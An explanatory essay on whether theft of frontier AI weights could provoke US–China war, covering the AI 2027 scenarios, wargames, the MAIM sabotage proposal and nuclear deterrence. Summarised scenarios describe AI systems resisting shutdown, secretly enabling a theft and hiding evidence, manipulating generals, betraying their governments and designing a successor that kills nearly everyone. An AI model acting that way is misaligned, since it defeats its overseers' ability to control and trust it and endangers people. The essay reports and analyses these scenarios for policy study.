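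Both governments then consider force. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, as a last resort if the American lead is threatened. The discussion in Beijing is more urgent. Some officials want to try another theft, while others urge action against Taiwan, where one company makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. China also asks for an arms control treaty, but American diplomats aren't interested.

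So in this scenario the thief has more reason than the victim to start a war, the reverse of the simplest route described earlier. This follows from what AI 2027 assumes about computing power. If the stolen weights had put China level or ahead, the Pentagon's plan would have been the urgent one.

| Step in the scenario | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| China waits for Agent-2 | It will get only one chance, and AI that speeds up research is worth the wait |
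| Washington retaliates quickly | Investigators know at once that China did it |
| Cyberattacks fail | China has already moved much of its computing power to an isolated site |
| China falls behind again | Chips limit research even when AI systems do the work |
| Both governments plan for force | A lead of months in AI can become a decisive military advantage |

The last assumption matters most. If generals needed years to turn better AI into better weapons, a two-month gap would give neither government a reason to plan an attack. The scenario might not become more peaceful if the third assumption failed, because cyberattacks that crippled DeepCent would leave Chinese leaders with fewer peaceful ways to catch up.

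### Two endings without a war

In the AI 2027 scenario, the public learns in October 2027 of evidence that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against its developers. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. China's DeepCent is two months behind, and committee members fear that stopping would give China the lead. The scenario has a separate ending for each decision.

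In the first ending, OpenBrain keeps developing its AI. DeepCent slips to three months behind, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the president agrees. During 2028, AI systems in each country persuade the generals that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm rapidly. They make peace in 2029 by replacing their AI systems with a jointly designed one. The new system is supposed to serve both nations but actually serves the two AI systems that designed it, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

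In the second ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. By December, the United States and China are level in the AI race. The American government has merged the leading companies' computing power, which gives OpenBrain five times as much as DeepCent. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses.

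China is therefore closest to choosing war when it has just caught up. This fits the bargaining model, because Chinese leaders can see that the United States' fivefold advantage in chips will soon put it far ahead, and they could not rely on any promise the United States made about how it would use that lead.

In February 2028 the president asks an AI adviser for options. It warns that racing for outright victory might provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one. The president chooses to race anyway, reasoning that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. No nuclear war follows, and the countries sign a treaty that summer.

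In both endings, the AI systems get around the commitment problem by designing a successor that will enforce the treaty and chips that can run nothing else. Once most chips on both sides are of this kind, neither government can easily break its word. Nobody has this technology now. The treaties are also fraudulent. In the second ending, China's AI secretly betrays its own government, which falls to a coup in 2030. A Chinese leader who had read *AI 2027* would have good reason to refuse such a treaty, even though it keeps the peace in the scenario.

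Neither ending includes a war, but this is not a prediction that there would be none. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that the second ending was harder to write because it was meant to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project expects a race to superintelligence to end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender", and the two endings cover only deals.

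### A theft that nobody notices

The AI Futures Project published another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in early 2026. It keeps the original scenario's dates but changes two main assumptions. In the new version, three American companies compete closely, with OpenBrain only a month ahead of the others, and Agent-4 resists when it expects OpenBrain to shut it down.

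China steals Agent-2 early in 2027, as before, and the White House again sends military and intelligence staff to protect the companies. This time there is also a second theft. By September, Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work and has goals of its own. It expects OpenBrain to discover those goals, so it lets the next Chinese attempt succeed and hides the evidence, and even the hackers don't know that they had help.

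In late October the American government orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, without knowing that China has a copy. By early November the United States has fallen behind China for the first time. American intelligence can see that DeepCent's model is vastly better than the one DeepCent had two months earlier, but does not know why. The president moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor whose AI seems more trustworthy.

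This is much closer to Sputnik than to the theft of Agent-2. American officials see a rival's achievement and have nobody to punish for it, so they reorganise at home. Such a calm response may not be realistic. China had already stolen one model that year, and officials would surely suspect that it had stolen another. They might retaliate on suspicion alone, and they would be right about the theft but unaware of Agent-4's part in it.

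The second theft also does more damage than the first. After the theft of Agent-2, the United States keeps its lead because it still has a better model in training and more chips. After the theft of Agent-4, it shuts that model down. China then freezes its copies too, but by then DeepCent's model has learned enough from them to be nearly as capable. A government that finds a dangerous flaw in its best AI would have to consider that a thief might already have gained a great deal from it.

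*AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario by the *AI 2027* authors, describes a future they would like to see. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China make a verified deal in the scenario to ban runaway intelligence explosions, which delays superintelligence until 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls the present course a "really scary status quo" and argues for spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

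### The scenario's dates and what has happened

AI 2027 places the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027, so nobody can test that part of the scenario yet, but the conditions that lead to it can be partly checked against events up to December 2026.

| | *AI 2027* | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up from AI | 1.5 times in early 2026, at least 2 by January 2027 | About 1.7 times at Anthropic in October |
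| Chinese lag | About 6 months in mid-2026 | 6 to 9 months by one estimate; 3 to 6 by DeepSeek's own |
| Security at leading companies | SL3 by mid-2026 | Between SL2 and SL3, or roughly SL3 |
| American computing power relative to China's | About 7 times in August 2027 | 7 to 9 times |
| Main Chinese site | About 2 million H100-equivalents by February 2027 | About 81,000 at Horinger, one of the largest |
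| Chinese AI companies | Pooling research under one leader | Releasing competing models |
| Theft of a leading model's weights | February 2027 | None publicly known |

The technical forecasts have held up well. The research speeds are close, though they may not be strictly comparable because the scenario's figures cover only better algorithms. This is more impressive because 2027 was early even by the writers' own estimates. It was their single most likely year for AI that could do all of a top engineer's coding, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2030. When Manuel reposted the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for critiques, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against such short timelines. By November 2026 the group's forecasters had come to expect that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive in 2027, about when it appears in the story.

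The political forecasts have done worse. No Chinese site approaches the one in the scenario, which would have about 25 times Horinger's computing power, and there is no public sign that Beijing has merged its AI companies. After a theft, China would therefore have more trouble using the stolen model than it does in the scenario, and American cyberattacks might do more harm to ordinary company data centres than they do to the scenario's isolated site. If hacking had a good chance of slowing China, an American president would have less need for missiles. But Chinese leaders who knew their data centres were vulnerable might fear losing everything they had gained, and might threaten retaliation sooner.

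### Games and exercises

*AI 2027* drew partly on wargames, in which people play governments or companies and respond to one another's moves. One such game, Intelligence Rising, began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and gained stricter rules the following year. Its players represent states, mainly the United States and China, and developers such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. Reviewing 43 games played over about four years, facilitators found that players who were losing the race often turned to military conflict. Players also regularly made international agreements but had trouble making them last.

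The losing players' behaviour fits the argument that a state falling behind has a motive to attack, but the game itself may partly explain it. A player who is about to lose has nothing to protect, because the cities and people on the board aren't real and the game will soon be over, while a country in second place in a real race would still have an economy, an army and a future to protect.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises have a narrower design. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear about an emergency that is also a sign of where AI is heading, work out what it means and recommend a response. They don't play out the following months, so the exercises can show what Americans might recommend first, but not how China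 would respond.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. All the players had the same briefing, so the difference came from views they already held. The result does not show that the belief in a lasting advantage caused the aggression, since people who favour tough policies towards China may also be quicker to adopt that belief. Either way, a president's choice after a theft might depend heavily on which advisers were in the room.

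A companion report with the same main title covers four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that players chose incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed for the crisis. A theft of model weights would raise the same difficulty, though the exercise wasn't about one. A government that blamed a foreign intelligence service might retaliate, while one that blamed a greedy employee would call the police, and one that blamed its own AI would shut it down. Choosing the wrong response could be worse than doing nothing. Girven, writing about the purpose of the series, said a future report would cover another scenario, Cyber Surprise.

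The exercise with the most powerful players was run on 21 July 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, with members of two House committees, one on homeland security and one on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, Democrats and Republicans together played the United States, and an AI agent played China. CSIS had trained the agent, also called Red Kraken, on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

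The crisis begins in the summer of 2027 over Taiwan, which China in effect quarantines while avoiding the word "blockade" (Defense One, 2026). American intelligence analysts then suspect that Chinese hackers have begun attacking ports, railways and airports that the United States would need to move its forces. Some attacks cause immediate disruption, and others seem meant to preserve access for later. The members of Congress had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that own them, and whether sending forces would deter China or make things worse. Reporters had to leave before the discussion so that the players could speak candidly.

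The exercise covers the fourth route to war, in which a race makes an existing dispute more dangerous, though nobody steals an AI model in Defense One's account of the crisis. It also shows how hard it would be to respond to a theft at such a time. If investigators found intruders at an AI company during a quarantine of Taiwan, officials would have to guess whether the intrusion was ordinary spying or part of the preparations for an attack.

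### How far to trust them

Exercises are good for revealing options that planners have overlooked and words that people understand differently. A general and a technology executive may both say that the country must "protect its lead" and discover only under pressure that one means bombing a data centre and the other means hiring more guards. A single run can be enough to expose such problems before a real crisis.

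Crisis exercises are bad at showing how likely a war is. The designers choose the crisis, so an exercise about a theft can at most suggest how people would react to one, not whether a theft will happen or be noticed. The number of runs is also small. Suppose none of six groups recommended an attack. Even if the groups were a fair sample of real governments, the true share that would attack could still be as high as 39 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If none of 43 groups recommended one, the limit would fall to 7 per cent. But more runs would not make the groups a fair sample, because many players already worry about AI and those who play China are often not Chinese.

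Replacing them with an AI agent solves only part of that problem. An agent trained on documented operations learns only from those that somebody detected, so its training may miss China's most skilful hacking. Peacetime cyber operations may also be a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do if they thought they were about to lose a war or a race.

Players also face no real consequences, and it is hard to know whether this makes them more or less aggressive. They may attack too readily because nobody will die, or be too restrained because they don't feel the fear and anger of officials whose country has just lost its most valuable secret. The short length of exercises probably makes them more warlike than real crises. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had six days to move from favoring an air strike to choosing a blockade, but an exercise that lasts an afternoon ends before players can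 change their minds like that.

*AI 2027* and Intelligence Rising both suggest that a country losing the race will consider war, but neither independently confirms the other. Wargames helped shape *AI 2027*, and the people who write about AI races often share assumptions with those who design games about them.

Comparisons within one exercise are more trustworthy than totals. A designer could tell half the groups that China has certainly stolen a model and the other half that it probably has, and keep everything else the same. The lack of real consequences, the short time and the unusual players would affect both halves. If the first half retaliated much more often, that would be fair evidence that certainty makes retaliation more likely, although neither half's rate of retaliation would be the chance of war.

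## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

After the theft in *AI 2027*, the American president orders cyberattacks to slow the thief down. Under a proposal published in March 2025, governments would threaten such attacks in advance, so that nobody tries to win the race outright. The proposal came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

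### How the threat would work

The argument starts with a state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. Its rivals find out, perhaps through spies or satellite images. They expect to suffer whether or not the project goes to plan, because a state that controlled a superintelligence could dominate them, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. They therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and if the state believes them, it stops trying to win alone. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the proposal published in TIME for the public, predicts that this form of deterrence will become "the default regime".

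In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sabotage is feasible because the best models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most AI companies have poor security and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

States would escalate step by step, beginning by spying on the rival's project to learn how advanced it was. If they were worried, they might secretly tamper with a training run to make the model worse. Open cyberattacks would come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres and power stations, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down before the next one. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, 2025), a review of the debate about the proposal,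 lists possible attacks including the assassination of leading researchers and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the United States.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest ways to keep the threats from escalating. Governments would tell one another which kinds of AI project they would sabotage and how they would escalate. They would let rivals inspect their data centres and build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid protecting their AI projects so well that rivals could no longer stop them. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

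### Prevention instead of retaliation

Mutual assured destruction threatens to punish a state after it attacks, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | An AI project that could bring dominance |
| Response | Destroy the attacker | Delay or disable the project |
| Timing | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
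| Depends on | Weapons that survive a first strike | Projects that rivals can see and damage |

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal way to keep order. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics judge the proposal by the wrong standard. They say MAIM does not need forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, and that it only has to work for some years, until states agree on something more stable. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

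But prevention has to be more reliable than retaliation. A large nuclear arsenal would still deter if only a tenth of it survived an attack, because that tenth could destroy many cities. Sabotage that leaves a tenth of an AI project running may only delay it. The comparison with Iran isn't encouraging either, since two rounds of strikes left its enriched uranium unaccounted for.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. A rival can fear sabotage without such proof, but the early attacks are also supposed to be a warning, and they can't warn a rival that doesn't recognize them as sabotage. If engineers blame faulty chips for a failed training run, the attack has delayed the project without deterring anyone. An open attack is a clearer warning but is more likely to start a war.

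### Applying the threat to a theft

MAIM is designed to stop a state from pulling far ahead, whereas a theft usually helps a state that is behind. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney say China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, which they see as a reason to doubt that the United States would ever dominate. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their essay, says stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. On this view, there is no need to retaliate for a theft, because it helps prevent the kind of monopoly that MAIM is meant to stop.

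The victim is unlikely to see it that way if the thief has taken an automated AI researcher. The thief might only want to keep up, or it might want to start an intelligence explosion and win. In both cases it would run the stolen system on as many chips as it could spare to do research, so the victim would have trouble telling which the thief intended. And if the victim attacked the thief to keep its own lead, other states might decide that the victim was the one trying to dominate.

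Bombing could not remove every copy of the stolen system, so the victim would have to attack the data centres that run it. Suppose the thief runs the system at four equal sites and each attack has a 70 per cent chance of disabling its target. The chance of disabling all four is 24 per cent. The most likely result, at 41 per cent, is that exactly one site survives. The thief would then continue its research at half its former speed, under the earlier rule that research speed rises with the square root of computing power.

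A government that found an intruder would still not know the intruder's purpose, because spies may break into the same networks to measure a rival's progress, steal its models or prepare sabotage. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold sees a "fine line" between monitoring a rival and stealing its secrets to win the race. MAIM requires a good deal of monitoring, and any intrusion the target discovers could look like theft.

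### Whether anyone could see the danger in time

Arnold's main objection is that governments can't see enough of one another's AI research to know when to act. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms matter too, as DeepSeek's R1 showed when it surprised American officials. Kaplan's disclosure about the size of Anthropic's training runs also supports this objection, since many ordinary-looking sites could host one.

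A government might miss a real bid for dominance, or it might see China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was racing to superintelligence. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a government watches 10,000 projects, of which 100 are real bids, and its analysts flag 90 per cent of the real bids and 5 per cent of the harmless projects. They would flag 90 real bids and 495 harmless projects, so only about 15 per cent of the alarms would be right. Waiting for better evidence would help, but a government that feared an intelligence explosion might not want to wait.

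Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states in an AI race would face the dangers of poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack even without MAIM. But a government that had publicly promised to sabotage certain projects would lose credibility if it hesitated, so the policy could make a false alarm more likely to end in an attack.

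In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the red line, the act that would trigger a response. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to explain where the line is and tell when somebody crosses it. The main red line that MAIM's defenders propose is thousands of AI systems designing their own successors without human involvement.

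Companies are likely to approach that point gradually. AI sped up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7 in October 2026, and it isn't obvious why a rival should attack when that factor reaches three rather than two or four. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools, and outsiders may never notice. Abecassis fears that a rival that waited for full automation might have too little time to respond.

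Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has tried to find out. However, a state that attacks a power grid knows it is doing something hostile, while an AI company might cross a vague line while doing what it considers ordinary research.

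Inspections would make the line easier to monitor, and MAIM's proponents suggest that the threat of sabotage could force a rival to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack when a rival crosses the line if it needs inspections to know that the rival has crossed it. It would have to threaten something it could already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, and the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

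### Whether sabotage would work

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can usually return to an earlier version after an attack. Cyberattacks that destroy hardware have limits too. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. If a similar attack destroyed 11 per cent of a country's AI chips, the square-root rule suggests that research would slow by about 6 per cent. In the wargames Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both countries continued their work, but more slowly.

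Physical attacks could do more damage, but Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fewer targets, because the most advanced research depends on a few very large sites. The number of targets depends largely on whether the attacker wants to interrupt one training run or stop a country's AI research altogether.

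Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic problem. The threat gives a government little reason to stop, because the state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals destroy it. As a rough calculation, suppose superintelligence is worth 20 times what the project costs, and sabotage has a 70 per cent chance of stopping it. The average gain from going ahead is then 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 times the cost. Sabotage would have to work at least 95 per cent of the time to remove that gain.

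Otherwise the rivals would have to threaten further punishment, worth more than five times the project's cost. Abecassis expects them to be pushed from stopping the project towards attacking other things the state values, which makes a wider war more likely. Leaders who dislike gambling might stop their project sooner than the calculation implies, but if they expected a rival to build superintelligence in their place, they might not stop at all.

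Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less dangerous methods. If it still refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn more about its intentions. Slowing a bid for dominance is a more modest aim than preventing one, but a few months' delay could give the two sides time to talk.

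The country threatening sabotage might also be too afraid to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an American policy document from 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American policy as evidence that vague threats work. If that policy does deter China, it could also deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on. Using missiles would be riskier still. Delaney notes that China seems to have none that could reach the United States without Americans fearing they might be nuclear.

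Rehman and colleagues fear that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other obsessively and misread what it saw. A state might also want to strike early, because a rival that had already reached superintelligence could probably block the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja blame these tensions on the pursuit of superintelligence and regard sabotage as self-defence against a state seeking total power. Most people don't see training an AI model as aggression, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments understand the stakes.

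Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he puts the chance that it would carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent. If it did so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one person's guesses, but they illustrate how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is probable.

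### Secrecy, leaks and fear

MAIM depends on rivals being able to see and damage one another's projects, so its supporters have a reason to oppose very strong security. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not aim for SL5, the highest security level. With weaker security, rivals could see more of what American companies were doing and sabotage it by cyberattack, so they would have less reason to use missiles. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted SL5 to protect the American lead.

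Secrecy also makes sabotage harder and therefore less tempting, and it keeps dangerous systems away from people who would use them less carefully. But a rival that can't see what is being built has to guess, and its military planners will consider the worst. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden and heavily protected race would invite "panic and uncontrolled escalation". They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers.

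Leaks could reassure a country that worries about a rival's lead in AI. If China expects to copy each American model soon after its release, it may never fear falling far behind, and Delaney lists this among the reasons it might not bother with sabotage. Spying can also reassure a country, as it did the United States about Soviet missiles in 1961.

However, a theft reassures only the thief. The victim may still believe it has a long lead, and then become alarmed when it discovers it doesn't. Leaks are also uneven. Chinese AI companies are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, according to Arnold, although many of them publish their models. China's shortage of chips could leave it behind even with the same models, so the reassurance might not last. In the earlier toy example, the theft of an automated researcher also left the United States with too short a lead for the six-month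 pause Aschenbrenner had in mind.

Either country can tolerate the theft of an ordinary model, but leakage looks like a bad way to keep the peace late in the race, when a single theft could suddenly shift the balance of power.

A better approach would be to guard the weights and methods but show rivals how large a project is and what it is for. Hendrycks and Khoja mention technology for verifying where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Neither is ready to support a treaty between countries that distrust each other.

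There may be no clean way to separate the two kinds of information. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about several of these problems in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by examining a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" and agree to make military systems recognisable, for instance with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to avoid losing access to valuable markets. But a thief already hiding a stolen model would have little reason to label it.

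Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far the others have got, and suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because hurried competitors neglect safety and security. The case for openness does not depend on speed, and a slower race would also give governments more time to develop inspections that reveal less.

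### Restraint and resilience

Abecassis would keep the threat of sabotage but draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the building of very large data centres. Rivals could see both more easily, and a state that respected the line would not come close to superintelligence, though it would also have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI. This limit might not prevent superintelligence forever because, as Rendall and colleagues note, better algorithms may eventually let people build it with widely available hardware.

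Mazarr would replace the threat with what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would gather the best intelligence it could on Chinese progress and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would make itself harder to hurt by dispersing and protecting its data centres, strengthening its cyber defences and preparing to recover from disasters. An attacker could then expect retaliation, much as in the Cold War.

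This plan depends on Mazarr's belief that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and that its military effects will take years. A rival would then never face a single moment when it had to strike or lose. He worries more about terrorists who use AI to make weapons and about AI that escapes human control, and neither country could solve those problems by bombing the other. But if AI research suddenly accelerated after a theft, each side would doubt that the other would keep its promises after a large shift in power. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough.

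His plan also has an internal conflict, because if two countries both hide their AI programmes, neither can get a good view of the other's. They could reduce the conflict by choosing protection that doesn't depend on concealment, such as spare power supplies and air defences, which make a data centre harder to disable but no harder to see.

In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's rapidly improving AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

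Better defences would give the victim of a theft an alternative to attacking the thief. In the first bargaining example, the victim preferred war because its chance of winning would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 if it waited. Defences could make peace the better choice even if they offset only part of the theft's benefit. If they kept the victim's chance of winning at 0.5, the best peaceful deal would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.64, more than the 0.6 from fighting now.

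But these measures would have to be in place before the theft, and strengthening power grids and armed forces takes years. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country that copes well with AI accidents and misuse will gain more from the technology in the long run, which gives governments a reason to start before a crisis. However, resilience would not stop a reckless rival from building a superintelligence it could not control, one of the dangers that led Hendrycks and his co-authors to propose sabotage.

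## Whether a nuclear-armed state would fight over an AI lead

If threats of sabotage failed and a rival got hold of an automated AI researcher, the victim's leaders would have to decide whether to attack. They might only damage the rival's computers in secret, or start a conventional war that could become nuclear. The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, so the decision would depend heavily on whether advanced AI could take that ability away, and on whether frightened leaders believe it could.

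### A stolen AI researcher in RAND's framework

Burdette and Demelash, who judged war over AGI unlikely, based their analysis on four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well different kinds of attack would work, the downsides of those attacks, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands a rival might make once it is stronger, so leaders who fear blackmail more than invasion may still want to attack.

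The pressure is greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up.

Suppose American investigators find that China copied an automated AI researcher a month ago and has started running it. As in the earlier toy example, the United States still has more computing power and can slowly rebuild a lead, so it has mainly lost the dominance it might have had later. A president who was counting on that dominance may see the theft as a disaster, while one who always expected China to keep up may see it as a setback. If China had more computing power, the same theft would let it overtake the United States, and either kind of president would have reason to worry.

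The later version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the finding that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This finding is harder to apply after a theft, because the monopoly may already be over. A US attack in the first few days, before Chinese engineers had the system working, might still preserve it. After that, the United States would be trying to take away a capability China already had.

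The attack would also have to work. Bombing could reduce the number of copies running, since running copies need chips, but it could not remove every copy of the file. If the United States destroyed three-quarters of the chips and China took six months to replace them, Chinese research would run at half speed under the square-root rule, and China would lose about three months. If the United States destroyed only a quarter, China would lose less than one month.

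A rival's computing power therefore gives a state reasons both to attack and to hold back. More chips make a thief more dangerous, but an attack achieves less when those chips are spread across many sites. A thief with few chips at one or two known sites is easy to hurt but can't do much with what it stole. The most tempting target has enough chips to catch up and keeps them in a few places.

A state has more to lose from some kinds of attack than from others. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that good defences deter a state only if it has a lot to lose by attacking. If it has almost nothing to lose, as with some ways of attacking AI projects, it has little reason not to try, however poor the odds. Missile strikes are riskier for the attacker. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, and China could presumably work out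 who had bombed its own.

When nuclear war is possible, the case for attacking to save an AI lead depends heavily on how bad leaders think losing it would be. Suppose that nuclear war would be 100 times as bad for a country as losing its lead. An attack that was certain to save the lead would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of nuclear war by less than 1 percentage point. If the attack saved only a tenth of the lead's value, the limit would be 0.1 points. But leaders who thought that losing the lead would be half as bad as nuclear war could accept up to 50 points of extra risk for an attack that was certain to save it. These figures are break-even points, not estimates of the real risk. They show why the RAND analysts worry about leaders who expect to end up at the mercy of an enemy bent on destroying them. The analysts write that such leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they thought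 they could avoid a general war.

Leaders who expect war anyway have another reason to attack. If Washington already expected to fight over Taiwan within a few years, it might prefer to do so before the stolen system improved Chinese weapons. If it expected relations to improve, it could treat the theft as ordinary spying. Mueller finds it odd that forecasters predict breathtaking technological change while assuming that the hostility between Washington and Beijing will not change.

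Applied to this theft, the variables suggest roughly the following.

| What the victim's leaders believe | What the thief has | Pressure to attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI will change armed forces slowly | Any amount of computing power | Low |
| A decisive advantage is near | Few chips | Moderate, mostly towards cheap sabotage |
| A decisive advantage is near | Many chips at a few known sites | Highest |
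| A decisive advantage is near | Many chips at many sites | Strong motive, but only a large war would achieve much |
| A decisive advantage is near | A system that several other countries also hold | Lower, because attacking one country would not restore the monopoly |

China might have less reason to attack than the United States would, even if it were behind. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy what they build and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system developed by a private company. If China planned to copy American AI, it would prioritize spying, and bombing the laboratories it spied on would be self-defeating. A working copy would also ease the fear of being left powerless, which motivates Chinese sabotage in Delaney's version of MAIM.

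### Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence

James Fearon, the political scientist who developed the bargaining model, thinks fears of a decisive advantage are exaggerated. In the same collection, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AGI made one country enormously rich, that country could not safely invade a rival that could destroy some of its cities.

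AGI would change this only if it made possible either a disarming first strike, which destroys a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them, or an almost perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned on the first attempt. Nobody can rehearse a nuclear first strike against a real enemy, whereas an AI system that manages air traffic can learn from ordinary flights. Fearon doesn't see how AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success, so a leader who ordered a strike would have to risk the country's cities on an untested estimate.

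The defender can also make the problem harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air and choosing its movements by coin toss, which no amount of intelligence can predict without more information. It can cut its nuclear command systems off from other networks and use codes printed on paper. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not hunt them. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer.

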